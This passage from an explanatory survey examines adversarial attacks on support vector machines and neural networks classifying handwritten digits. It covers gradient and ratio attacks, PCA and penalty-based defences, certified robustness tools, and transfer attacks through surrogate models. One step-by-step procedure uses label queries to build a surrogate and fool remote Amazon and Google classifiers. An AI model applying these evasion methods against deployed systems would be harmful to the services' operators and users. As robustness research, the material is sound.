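Han and Rubinstein wanted to predict a machine's vulnerability without attacking it. Their measure is the share of support vectors whose nearest support vector of the other class is within an L2 distance of 2/√γ. A low share should indicate a machine that is hard to attack. Two points exactly 2/√γ apart have an RBF similarity of exp(−4), or about 0.018.

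The reasoning is that when opposing support vectors are further apart than this, a gap opens between the classes where neither class's support vectors have much influence. A digit that moves away from its own class may then not move towards the other. The problem is the gradient's direction more than its size, because Han and Rubinstein's step rule rescales the gradient, so a nearly flat g does not slow their attack.

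For 3s turned into 4s, the measure follows the success rate well. At γ = 0.01, the share of support vectors that passed the check and the attack's success rate were both 100%. They were 61.7% and 53.4% at γ = 0.05, and 0.29% and 14.8% at γ = 0.125. The measure follows the success rate less well elsewhere. On USPS at γ = 0.06, 98.3% of the support vectors passed the check for turning 1s into 0s, but the attack succeeded only 8.0% of the time.

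The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the share and the success rate would correlate whether or not one explains the other. The threshold 2/√γ shrinks as γ grows, so the share would fall even if the support vectors stayed the same, and the success rate also falls as γ grows.

An attacker can find the boundary even when there is a gap between the classes. The straight line from a correctly classified 3 to a correctly classified 4 must cross the boundary, and the attacker can locate the crossing by repeatedly halving the interval, without any gradient. A crossing exists at every value of γ, though the image there may look like a blend of the two digits.

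### Ten classes and a better attack

Han and Rubinstein classified each image as the digit with the highest of ten scores, as Cortes and Vapnik had done. The plain attack lowers the top score, f₁. It succeeded on about 92% of the MNIST digits against RBF machines with γ = 0.05, and on about 24% against machines with γ = 0.5. The machines with γ = 0.5 also classified more unaltered digits correctly, 95% compared with 87%.

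They then tried a different attack, which follows the ratio f₁/f₂ downhill, where f₂ is the second-highest score. Its gradient is

∇(f₁/f₂) = (f₂∇f₁ − f₁∇f₂)/f₂².

If both scores are positive, a step against this gradient combines a direction that lowers f₁ with one that raises f₂. The plain attack does not use f₂, which may fall along with f₁ and so remain below it.

An invented example shows why this matters so much for RBF kernels. Suppose two classes have one support vector each, at (0, 0) and (3, 0), with equal coefficients, no constant b and γ = 1. The image starts at (0, 0.5). The plain attack moves it straight up, away from the first support vector. Both scores shrink towards zero, but f₁ remains e⁹, or about 8,100, times as large as f₂ however far the image moves. The ratio is exp(9 − 6x₁), where x₁ is the image's first coordinate, so the ratio attack moves the image to the right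 and changes its class once x₁ passes 1.5. Following the difference f₁ − f₂ would hardly help, because f₁ is so much larger that it determines almost all of the gradient. Han and Rubinstein reject the difference because it can fail in the same way as the plain attack.

The ratio attack succeeded on all 800 digits tested against each of five RBF machines with γ = 0.5. It also succeeded every time at other values of γ between 0.01 and 10. The low success rate of 24% was therefore due to a weak attack.

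The successful attacks changed the digits by an average L1 distance of between 17.4 and 18.1, about the same as for the minority of digits that the plain attack had flipped. Linear machines with C = 1000 needed between 19.3 and 20.9 under the same ratio attack. By this measure, the RBF machines, which had seemed robust, were slightly easier to fool than the linear ones.

On USPS, the ratio attack raised the success rate from the plain attack's 38.2% to only 71.2%. Han and Rubinstein found that f₂ was always negative there, and they take the result as support for their view that a wide gap between classes makes a machine more robust. But when f₂ is negative, one way to lower the ratio is to raise f₁, which is the opposite of what the attacker needs, so the remaining failures may again come from the attack rather than from the machine's robustness.

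The same problem arose in attacks that tried to turn each MNIST digit into each of the other nine. These attacks usually worked, but against the RBF machine they rarely produced a 0, whose score was always negative. Turning the digit into a 6 first and then into a 0 doubled the success rate.

The ratio attack does not apply to two classes, because the second score is −g, so the ratio is −1 for every image and its gradient is zero. Han and Rubinstein tried no other attack on the pairs, so it is unclear from their paper whether the 5.3% for 3s turned into 4s reflects a robust boundary or the same weakness in the attack. The ten-class result is a good reason to suspect that the attack is weak.

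### A penalty to match the attack

A defender can also change how the SVM trains. According to Han and Rubinstein, *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu et al., 2016) had already examined how an SVM's robustness depends on its regularisation term, its kernel and kernel parameters, and how heavily it penalises errors. The regularisation term penalises large weights in the training objective, and in the standard SVM it is ½w·w. For a linear machine, the formulas for the smallest change show which penalty suits which attack.

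The earlier invented classifier has 784 weights of ±0.05. Another could give the same digit the same score with four weights of ±0.7, ignoring all the other pixels. Both weight vectors have the same L2 length, so the standard penalty is the same for both.

| Smallest change that reaches the boundary | 784 small weights | Four large weights |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.038 | 0.54 |
| L2 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
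| L1 | 30 | 2.1 |

The second machine uses only four pixels, so it withstands an attacker who can shift every pixel a little but fails almost immediately against one who can repaint a few pixels. The theorem of Xu and colleagues pairs each kind of attack with a penalty that defends against it. For small shifts to every pixel, the penalty is on ‖w‖₁, which favours sparse weight vectors. For repainting a few pixels, it is on the largest weight, which favours evenly spread weights. The cap that Dekel and colleagues put on each weight works in the same way as this second penalty.

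Sparsity therefore helps against L∞ attacks but hurts against L1 attacks. The 2013 demonstration limited the L1 size of the change, but its SVM used the standard L2 penalty, which matches neither type of attack. It would take an experiment to find out how much a matching penalty would have helped, because changing the penalty also changes the scores and the accuracy, which the example holds fixed.

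### Training on fewer directions

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, changed the SVM's inputs rather than the SVM itself. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most. The classifier trains and predicts using only an image's coordinates along the first few of these directions.

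This may seem pointless, because a linear SVM can already ignore any direction by giving it no weight. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that ordinary training has no reason to do so, since it does not aim for robustness. They also show that transforming the images amounts to changing the penalty. If B is an invertible matrix and the SVM trains on Bx instead of x, the penalty on the pixel weights w becomes

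½ wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

(The paper prints B and Bᵀ in the opposite order, which makes no difference if B is symmetric.) In the two-pixel case, suppose B multiplies the second pixel by 0.1. The penalty is then ½(w₁² + 100w₂²), so a given weight on the second pixel is penalised a hundred times as heavily as before. Dropping a direction is the extreme case, in which its weight must be zero.

PCA thus blocks the directions in which digits hardly vary, towards which Tanay and Griffin saw the boundary tilt when C was large. The whitening that made their machines so fragile instead enlarges those directions until regularisation penalises relying on them no more than relying on any others.

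A linear SVM also allows an unusually clean test of the defence. With ten classes, the smallest L2 change that takes a digit from its class y to another class t is

(g_y(x) − g_t(x))/‖w_y − w_t‖,

and the attacker picks the t for which this is smallest. PCA followed by a linear SVM is still linear in the pixels, so an attacker who knows about the defence can use the same formula. Apart from the limits on pixel values, there is no better attack that the test could have missed.

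Bhagoji and colleagues report that their defence increased the change an attacker needed by up to five times and reduced the success rate of changes of a fixed size by a factor of 2 to 50. In most cases, it lowered accuracy by between 0.5% and 2%. These ranges cover neural networks as well as SVMs, and human activity data as well as MNIST, so they do not isolate the gain for a linear SVM on digits. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is only a partial solution, since success rates did not always become negligible.

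### Proving that no attack exists

When the decision boundary is curved, a stronger attack might still find a smaller perturbation that changes the prediction. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance from a digit to the boundary. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction. Researchers call this guarantee certified robustness.

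*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents SAVer, a program that searches for such proofs. If each pixel may change by up to δ while staying between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a box around the original. SAVer computes lower and upper bounds on g that hold throughout the box. If both bounds have the same sign, every image in the box gets the same label and SAVer certifies the digit. If zero lies between them, the result is inconclusive.

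For a linear SVM with two classes, the lowest g is easy to compute because it occurs at the corner of the box where every pixel has moved against the sign of its weight. Its value is g(x) − δ‖w‖₁ if no pixel runs into its limits. The bounds are exact, so the same calculation certifies a digit and finds the optimal attack on it. If a digit of the positive class fails the test, that corner is an adversarial version of it.

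With an RBF kernel, g is a sum over many support vectors, and every pixel appears in every term. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the range of each term separately and adds the ranges. In an invented example with a single pixel, the positive class has support vectors at 0.2 and 0.8, and the pixel can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. With γ = 1, each similarity is at least 0.78, so interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 1.56 for their sum. The true minimum is higher, at 1.77, because the pixel cannot be 0.7 for one support vector and 0.3 for the other at the same time.

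Ranzato and Zanella reduce this error with affine forms. They write each pixel as its original value plus δεⱼ, where the unknown εⱼ lies between −1 and 1, and carry εⱼ through the calculation. Opposite effects of the same pixel on the terms for different support vectors can then cancel. Squares and exponentials are not linear in εⱼ, so the program replaces them with linear approximations and collects the largest possible errors in one extra term.

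They illustrate the gain with a two-pixel SVM that has a quadratic kernel and four support vectors. Interval arithmetic places g between −9.2 and 12.7, a range that includes both signs and so leaves open whether the class can change. Affine forms place g between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the class cannot change. Neither method is tighter in every case, so SAVer runs both and keeps the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound.

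To classify all ten digits, Ranzato and Zanella combined the votes of 45 SVMs, one for each pair of digits. SAVer counts an undecided SVM as a possible vote for either of its two digits. This loses some precision even if its result for every pair is exact, because two SVMs may change their votes on different images in the box, but SAVer has to allow for both changes on the same image.

The table shows the share of digits that Ranzato and Zanella certified, using images from the first 100 in the MNIST test set. It includes two neural networks for comparison, with figures they read off another team's charts.

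| Largest change per pixel | RBF SVM | Degree-9 polynomial SVM | Network trained against attacks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

For the RBF machine, these figures rule out every attack of the stated size on the digits tested, known or unknown. The comparison with the networks is less reliable because a different program certified them, and a low certified share may mean either that a network is fragile or that the program's bounds are loose.

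The certified sizes are also small. A change of 0.030 is less than 8 grey levels, a tenth of what Han and Rubinstein allowed per pixel in their tighter tests. The budget of the 2013 attack, spread evenly, comes to 0.025 per pixel and would fall within the certified range. But that attack could concentrate its changes, and changing a single pixel by more than 0.030 puts the image outside that range. An L∞ certificate therefore gives hardly any protection against an attacker with an L1 budget.

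Of the kernels that Ranzato and Zanella compared on the full test set, RBF had the highest share of certified digits. That share fell when they trained the RBF machine on more images, which they attribute to overfitting. Approximation error could also explain the drop, because more training images usually mean more support vectors, and each one adds error to the bounds. The program may then certify fewer digits even if the boundary has not moved closer to them.

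SAVer can also certify a digit against arbitrary changes to a frame around the edge of the image. It succeeded more often on MNIST than on pictures of clothing, presumably because the edges of MNIST images contain little information. By contrast, the machines Tanay and Griffin trained on rescaled pixels relied mainly on pixels near the edge. Ranzato and Zanella only scaled the grey levels to between 0 and 1, which does not exaggerate the importance of pixels that rarely have ink.

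### Tighter bounds

Some of the digits that SAVer could not certify were safe. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, proved many of them safe with a different method, which writes the computation of g as a chain of simple steps. For an RBF kernel, the steps are to subtract a support vector from the image, square the differences, add them up, take the exponential and form the weighted sum.

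Finding the lowest g in the box is hard because the output of each step must equal the input of the next. Liu and colleagues drop these equalities and instead add each violation to g, weighted by a number called a multiplier. A real image satisfies every equality, so the added terms are zero and the minimum of the relaxed problem is a lower bound on the true minimum. If this bound is positive for at least one choice of multipliers, a digit of the positive class keeps its label throughout the box. For the other class, they apply the same argument to −g. The relaxed problem also splits into many small ones that are easy to solve, and the program adjusts the multipliers step by step to raise the bound.

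Liu and colleagues compared the new method with SAVer on SVMs that separate 0 from 1 and 4 from 9. All of these SVMs classified every unaltered image in the test correctly. For the linear SVMs, both programs certified the same share of digits, as expected, because SAVer's bounds are already exact there. The new method did as well or slightly better for polynomial kernels, and significantly better for the RBF kernel. For alterations of a given size, fewer digits could be certified for 4 against 9 than for 0 against 1, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the similarity of 4s and 9s. Their charts cover only 100 test images per dataset, and they concede that the method is no faster than SAVer.

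### Newer attacks on kernel machines

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) returned to attacks with stronger tools than the 2017 researchers had used. They tested SVMs and two related methods, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, which build the same kind of kernel sum but train it with different losses. The datasets included QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

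Kernel SVMs held up better than ordinarily trained neural networks as the permitted change grew, but they were still vulnerable to large changes. On KMNIST, with changes of up to 40 grey levels per pixel, an SVM with an RBF kernel classified 16.2% of the images correctly, compared with 28.0% and 20.1% for two neural networks trained to resist attacks. Kernel logistic regression with the same type of kernel reached 73.4%, but it was less accurate on unaltered images than almost all the other models.

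Yadav and colleagues also found that narrower kernels (larger γ) made the machines more robust. They cite Han and Rubinstein for the same finding but do not mention that it did not hold under the ratio attack for ten classes on MNIST. They did not use the ratio attack themselves. Their attacks follow the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on differences between scores. Han and Rubinstein had argued that following such differences can fail just as the plain attack does.

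To check their results, Yadav and colleagues ran a second attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs instead of computing gradients, and they found no sign that the SVMs only appeared robust. The second attack can expose misleading gradients, but it follows the same slopes, so both attacks may end up in a gap between the classes if the true slope leads there. They concede that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but think this unlikely because the loss should be smooth.

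They also propose a way to train kernel machines against attack. For two classes and L∞ changes of up to ε, the classifier f minimises

Σᵢ [loss on xᵢ + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ measures the size of f in the kernel's space. For a small enough ε, an attacker can shift f(xᵢ) by at most about ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁, so the extra term charges each training image for the damage an attacker could do to it. Unlike the theorem of Xu and colleagues, this gives every image its own budget.

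The method requires a loss without kinks, which rules out the standard SVM loss, so Yadav and colleagues used it for kernel logistic regression. It made those machines more robust to the attacks they tried, but on pictures of clothing the resulting classifier was the least accurate of all the models compared on unaltered images. The method does not provide a certificate, because the slope at a training image does not limit how f behaves further away. Yadav and colleagues wanted to prove that some kernel machines are more robust than neural networks, but the curved boundaries made this difficult, so they estimated the distances by attacking the images.

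## Transfer between classifiers and the link to neural networks

An attacker who cannot compute g for the target machine can attack a surrogate instead. Biggio and colleagues tested this in 2013 on PDF files but not on digits. They left better ways of building a small but representative training set for the surrogate to later work. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) developed such a method on MNIST in *Transferability in Machine Learning*.

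### Training a surrogate

The attacker in their procedure sees only the digit that the target names for each image, not its scores:

1. Collect a few images of the kind the target classifies. Papernot and colleagues used 100 MNIST test digits.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers as labels.
3. Train a surrogate on these images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each old one, x′ = x + λ sign(∇f(x)), where f is the surrogate's output for the digit that the target named and λ is 0.1. Get the target's labels for the new images, add them to the training set and retrain. Repeat this step several times.
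5. Attack the finished surrogate.
6. Send the altered digits to the target.

Step 4 generates images on which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them correct the surrogate near its boundary. Doubling the set every round would take 102,400 queries over ten rounds, so Papernot and colleagues added only 400 randomly chosen new images per round after the third, which reduced the total to 3,600. They also found that the surrogate became more accurate if λ changed sign every three rounds.

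With the sign changes but without the cap on queries, a neural network surrogate agreed with a linear SVM on 83.8% of the test digits, and a logistic regression surrogate on 82.2%. An SVM surrogate matched 79.8% of another SVM's labels but only 12% of a neural network's or a logistic regression model's, barely better than the 10% expected from random guessing. Papernot and colleagues suspect the boundaries that SVMs learn, but a more likely cause is the separate rule they wrote for generating new images with an SVM. Logistic regression also has flat boundaries, and in the basic version of the procedure a logistic regression surrogate matched 65% of the neural network's labels and 72% of the logistic regression model's.

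They also attacked digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them on MNIST. Using a logistic regression surrogate built with 800 queries, they altered digits so that Amazon's model misclassified 96.2% of them and Google's misclassified 88.9%. Both models misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, or about 76 grey levels. Amazon's documentation describes its model as logistic regression, and Google had not disclosed its model's type. The results therefore show that the procedure works against a remote service, but they provide no evidence about SVMs.

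### When an attack carries over

Two classifiers can agree on most ordinary digits and still have different weaknesses. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what else has to match. Suppose the attacker changes a digit by an L2 distance s, straight against the surrogate's gradient, and let θ be the angle between that gradient and the target's. The target's g then falls by about

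s‖∇g‖ cos θ,

and by exactly this much if the target is linear. A direct attack on the target has θ = 0, so a transferred attack needs a change 1/cos θ times as large.

In the two-pixel machine with w = (1, −1), a direct attack on the image (0.8, 0.3) has to change it by 0.35 to reach the boundary. An attack computed on a surrogate with weights (1, −0.2), which are at an angle of about 34° to the target's weights, reaches the target's boundary at (0.383, 0.383) after a change of 0.42. At 60° the change would have to be twice as large as in a direct attack, and at 80° almost six times as large.

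Even an angle of 80° is far from what chance would produce. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given one has a standard deviation of 1/28, and the cosine of 80° is about five times that. So when an attack transfers, the two boundaries share a direction of weakness, but they may be only slightly similar if the attack changed the image by a large amount.

The formula also contains the size of the target's gradient. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same type, and in their tests the classifier with the largest gradients was not the easiest to fool. This makes sense because doubling w and b doubles the gradient of a linear machine without moving its boundary.

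Linear machines trained on separate samples of digits have an obvious reason to line up. The difference between the average 3 and the average 7 is nearly the same in any large sample, and each machine's weight vector points partly along it. Suppose two weight vectors make angles δ₁ and δ₂ with that line and otherwise have nothing in common. Then

cos θ = cos δ₁ cos δ₂.

Tanay and Griffin's SVMs tilted from 4° at the smallest C to 83° at the largest. On this simple model, two machines tilted by 4° are practically interchangeable. Against a target tilted by 83°, an attack through a surrogate tilted by 4° needs about eight times the change of a direct attack, and one through a surrogate tilted by 83° needs 67 times. Attacks between real machines should need less, since some of the tilt improves accuracy and is therefore probably shared between them. But the model predicts that an SVM with a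 small C makes a better surrogate whatever the target's C.

### The effect of C on transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested this prediction, though they did not derive it from tilting. They trained target classifiers on 5,900 MNIST images of 8s and 9s and surrogates on another 5,900 with their true labels, without querying the targets. They altered 1,000 test digits within a fixed L2 limit and repeated the experiment ten times with different splits of the data. The linear SVMs used C = 0.01 or 100, and the RBF SVMs used C = 1 or 100 with γ = 0.01.

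The machines with the larger C made more errors when attacked directly with an L2 limit of 1, which is about 9 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. Attacks crafted on the machines with the smaller C, used as surrogates, were more effective against other classifiers. Both results hold for both kernels with p-values below 0.01. The test counts how many of the ten repetitions agree, and nine would give a p-value of about 0.02, so all ten must have agreed in each case.

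A small C makes an SVM harder to attack directly but more useful as a surrogate for attacking another classifier. These low-complexity surrogates worked almost as well when trained on only 1,180 images, a fifth of the data.

Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of simpler models. An attack on an irregular function may stop in a local optimum that the target doesn't have, and the function itself may change a lot from one training sample to the next. Both effects are plausible for an RBF machine. To find better optima, they also started some attacks on nonlinear classifiers from an image of the other class, moved to within the allowed distance of the original. A linear SVM has no local optima, so the advantage of a small C must come from the direction of w in that case, as the tilting model predicts.

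Across all the classifiers tested, pairs with more similar gradients also had more similar perturbations. This correlation is partly built in, because a linear machine's L2 perturbation is a multiple of its gradient, apart from the effect of limits on pixel values. A second correlation is more informative. The more similar the gradients of the surrogate and target were, the closer the target's error rate under the transferred attack came to its error rate under a direct attack.

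### From one SVM to another

Two studies measured how often altered digits transfer between SVMs when any wrong answer among the ten digits counts as a success. Papernot and colleagues split the MNIST training data into five separate sets of 10,000 images, trained a linear SVM on each, and tested the digits altered for each SVM on the other four. Han and Rubinstein, who trained on similar subsets, put Papernot and colleagues' success rate at around 40%. Han and Rubinstein's own rates were 54% to 71% between linear SVMs and 65% to 72% between RBF SVMs with γ = 0.5.

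The attacks differ in nearly every respect, so the higher rates do not show that the boundaries are more alike than Papernot and colleagues found. Papernot and colleagues moved each digit once, by an L2 distance of 1.5 against the weight vector of the correct class. (They describe this direction as "orthogonal to the weight vector", but their formula moves the digit along it.) They chose 1.5 because it was just enough to fool the attacked machine almost every time, so some digits probably ended up only slightly past its boundary. Their attack lowers the correct digit's score without deliberately raising any other digit's score.

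Han and Rubinstein used their ratio attack, which took 15 steps of growing size and kept moving deeper into the new class after the surrogate's answer changed. If the same pixel had the steepest slope at every step and kept moving in the same direction, it would change by at least 200 of its 255 grey levels. They also counted the attack as a success if the target gave a wrong answer at any step, so the attack had up to 15 chances per digit instead of one. In 7% to 11% of cases, the target's answer changed before the surrogate's.

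The RBF figures still show that the directions the ratio attack found are not peculiar to one training set, even on machines that the plain attack had rarely fooled. Each rate comes from 800 digits and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so most of the spread between 65% and 72% could be chance. Han and Rubinstein also tried the altered digits on an RBF network, a related but different kind of classifier, and fooled it 61% to 69% of the time. Attacking that network directly with the ratio method worked 74% of the time.

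Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial digits made against logistic regression models transferred at rates above 94%. They suggest that SVMs resisted better because training maximises their margin. However, they altered the digits for logistic regression by 0.3 per pixel. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat 0.25 per pixel as equivalent to an L2 distance of 5 for the SVM, because both gave the same average L1 change. By that standard, the digits for logistic regression changed about four times as much as those for the SVMs, which could explain the gap even if the margin had no effect.

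### Between different kinds of classifiers

To test transfer between methods, Papernot and colleagues trained one classifier of each type on 50,000 digits and made the attacks more comparable. The altered digits for the SVM, logistic regression and neural network had an average L1 change of 11.5% of the maximum, or about 90 for a 28 × 28 image. This is more than four times the limit of 19.6 in the 2013 demonstration. The SVM attack used an L2 change of 5, while a natural 3 and a natural 7 can be only 3.96 apart.

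The SVM misclassified 91.4% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression. This is expected of two linear classifiers trained on the same images with different losses. Random noise of the same size would rarely fool the SVM, since a linear classifier typically tolerates about 12 times as much random change as worst-case change.

The neural network was the most resistant to digits altered for other classifiers. It misclassified at most 38.3% of the altered digits from any source, including those made for the SVM. A decision tree, which classifies an image by checking one pixel after another against a threshold, misclassified between 47.2% and 89.3%. A majority vote of all five classifiers gave little protection, as digits altered for logistic regression changed its answer 44.1% of the time. The attack on the decision tree changed the images by only about 1% of the maximum, so the transfer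 of its examples cannot be compared fairly with the rest.

Demontis and colleagues found a reason why trees are easy targets. One tree they inspected had a rule that sent an image towards "8" if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The transferred attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, or about 7 grey levels. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this by accident, even if the two classifiers' boundaries have hardly any similarity.

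### Small changes that fool neural networks

In December 2013, three months after the altered 3 appeared in Prague, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network give almost any answer. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they wanted the smallest L2 change r for which the network's answer to x + r is l, with all pixels between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised

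c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients and an estimate of curvature. The loss is low when the network is confident in the wrong label, and c sets the price of changing the image. They ran this for different values of c until they found the best one. (The paper asks for the smallest c that produces the wrong label. As the formula stands it should be the largest, because a larger c favours a smaller change.)

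According to Demontis and colleagues, it is now widely accepted that images misclassified with high confidence, which Biggio and colleagues aimed for, transfer better than minimally changed images like these. The angle formula suggests why, since an image that only just crosses one classifier's boundary may not cross another's.

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues compared neural networks with three softmax classifiers. Like a ten-class linear SVM, a softmax classifier computes one linear score per digit and picks the highest, but it trains with a different loss. The three differed in λ, here the weight of the penalty on w, so a large λ acts like a small C. Szegedy and colleagues altered the training images until the classifier under attack misclassified all of them, then tested them on the other classifiers. The table shows the error rates. The size of the change is the root mean square over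 all pixels, and multiplying it by 28 gives the L2 size.

| Images altered to fool | Size of change | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 1 | Network, layers of 100 | Network, layers of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original images) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 0.10 | 87.1% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% |
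| Network, layers of 100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Network, layers of 200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.30 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% |

At least on digits, a linear classifier can be as fragile as a deep network. Changes of about 0.06 were enough to fool both networks and the linear classifier with the weakest penalty, although the networks misread only about 1.6% of unaltered test digits, compared with 7.4% for the linear classifier. The linear classifier with λ = 1 withstood more than twice as much change but misread 20% of the unaltered test digits.

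The transfer figures have to be compared with the first row. Images altered for the linear classifier with the weakest penalty rarely fooled the other models. They raised the error rate of the classifier with λ = 1 by only 1.5 percentage points, from an already high 21.2%. Images altered for the classifier with λ = 1 fooled both networks almost half the time, but these images had also been changed more than twice as much. The higher transfer from this classifier agrees with what Demontis and colleagues later found about strongly regularised surrogates. Their evidence is better because they set the same limit on how much each attack could change an image.

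The size of the changes alone cannot explain the transfer, however. Random noise twice as strong as the largest of these changes caused error rates of only 5% and 4.3% on the two networks. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on two separate halves of the MNIST training set and reported that a relatively large share of the altered images still transferred. They conclude that adversarial examples are not just the result of overfitting to one training set. Under the tilting explanation, this limits how much of the tilt can come from random features of a sample, because each sample would tilt the boundary differently.

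The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes the reasons for transfer as unknown but cites a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues. On this view, the vulnerability is a property of the dataset, which contains patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can erase. Different classifiers learn the same patterns and so share the weakness. The toy images of vertical and horizontal lines are a clear case, since a small change in brightness will fool every accurate linear classifier on at least some of them. The proposal is harder to test on real digits because nobody has a list of the patterns in advance.

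According to the survey, an image altered to fool one large image network often causes an error in a second, but rarely the specific error the attacker chose. This difference cannot appear in a test on 3s and 7s, because each image has only one possible wrong label.

### Who came first?

Biggio and Roli object to a growing number of papers that, at least implicitly, date the study of such attacks from 2014, the year they give for the results of Szegedy and colleagues. They trace it to work on spam filters in 2004 and 2005, which they say produced the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They also cite a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments and still earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials fooled identity checks. In their view, deep learning researchers rediscovered phenomena that others had already explored.

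This evidence settles the age of the field, but not who first found that a change too small to see can alter the answer of an accurate image classifier. Szegedy and colleagues have a strong claim to that finding. They introduced the name "adversarial examples" for such images, and they report success with every image they tried, on three kinds of data. For 64 photographs, the average change was 0.0065, about a tenth of what the digits needed. Biggio and colleagues limited the L1 size of the change to their 3 but did not require it to be imperceptible, and they described how the altered digit looked without claiming that it looked untouched.

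Biggio and colleagues have a better claim than Szegedy and colleagues to the gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, because they had already evaded RBF SVMs and small neural networks that detected malicious PDF files. Szegedy and colleagues tested no kernel machines, but they present their main result as a failure, in deep networks, of the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods, which might suggest that kernel machines were safe. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, later noted that people often took the 2013 findings for a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers have it too.

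Biggio and Roli write that their 2013 paper was the first to show transfer between learning algorithms, and that work on deep networks followed. The paper's PDF test did come first, but its attacker knew which type of classifier to imitate, so it showed transfer between two classifiers of the same type. Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer between linear classifiers and networks, and between networks of different designs. The 2020 survey credits them with the idea and does not mention the PDF test when discussing it.

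*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples. It defines them as inputs to a neural network that have been changed so slightly that a person sees no difference from the original picture. By that definition, neither the spam nor the altered 3 qualifies. Under a broader definition that includes any classifier and requires only that the true class stay the same, the spam messages came first, and the altered 3 qualifies only if people still read it as a 3.

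## Whether people still read the altered digits correctly

Biggio and colleagues printed their altered 3 and limited how much its pixels could change in total, but didn't test whether people could still read it. Later work on SVMs did much the same. For example, Bhagoji and colleagues printed five test digits (7, 2, 1, 0 and 4) above altered versions that a linear SVM classified as 9, 9, 3, 2 and 0, and otherwise measured similarity by pixel distance. They also wrote that changing every pixel by the same amount "models perception better", but attacking a classifier can't test that claim about people.

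The printed images are some evidence that people can still read the altered digits, since any reader of the paper can look at them. But the researchers chose which images to print, and the reader sees the original next to the altered version and so already knows what the digit is supposed to be. Someone who saw only the altered digit might read it differently.

### Invisible, legible or ambiguous

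Three different claims tend to get mixed up here:

- The change is invisible, so a person cannot tell the altered image from the original.
- The change is visible, but people still read the digit as before.
- The digit has become ambiguous, so people disagree about it or cannot name a digit at all.

An altered digit that the SVM misclassifies is an adversarial example if people can still read it correctly, whether or not they can see the change. An ambiguous digit has no clear true class for the SVM to get wrong.

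Each claim also needs its own test. To test whether a change is invisible, researchers have to ask people whether they see it. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), online participants reported when changes to photographs became visible. Asking people which digit they see tests legibility, and they may answer correctly even when the change is obvious. Testing for ambiguity requires asking many people and checking whether their answers differ.

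Biggio and colleagues do not claim that their changes were invisible. They describe the λ = 0 image, made without the mimicry term, as weakly resembling a 7, while the caption says it does not resemble one. Neither remark says that the image still looks like a 3. Their explanation of why the attack works even suggests that it does not, because they say the attack makes the image "sufficiently dissimilar from the malicious class", which here is the 3s. They may have meant dissimilar only as far as the SVM is concerned. The λ = 0 image is probably visibly altered but still legible, though this is a guess that nobody has tested.

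The λ = 10 image, made with the mimicry term, is ambiguous if it is a mixture, as the caption describes it. But according to the text, the altered images "strongly resemble the target class", in which case the SVM's classification may be correct. Either way, the image is a poor adversarial example, though it may still illustrate what mimicry does.

### The same distance, a different digit

The limit on total pixel change cannot settle the matter, and a tiny example shows why. In a made-up font of 3 × 5 pixels, a 3 and a 9 differ by a single pixel:

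```
###     ###
..#     #.#
###     ###
..#     ..#
###     ###
```

If ink is 1 and blank paper is 0, filling in the missing pixel changes the image by 1 in L1 distance and turns the 3 into a 9. An L1 limit of 1 also allows each of the 15 pixels to change by 1/15, or 17 grey levels, making the ink slightly paler and the paper slightly darker. This lowers the contrast by 13%, and everyone still sees a 3.

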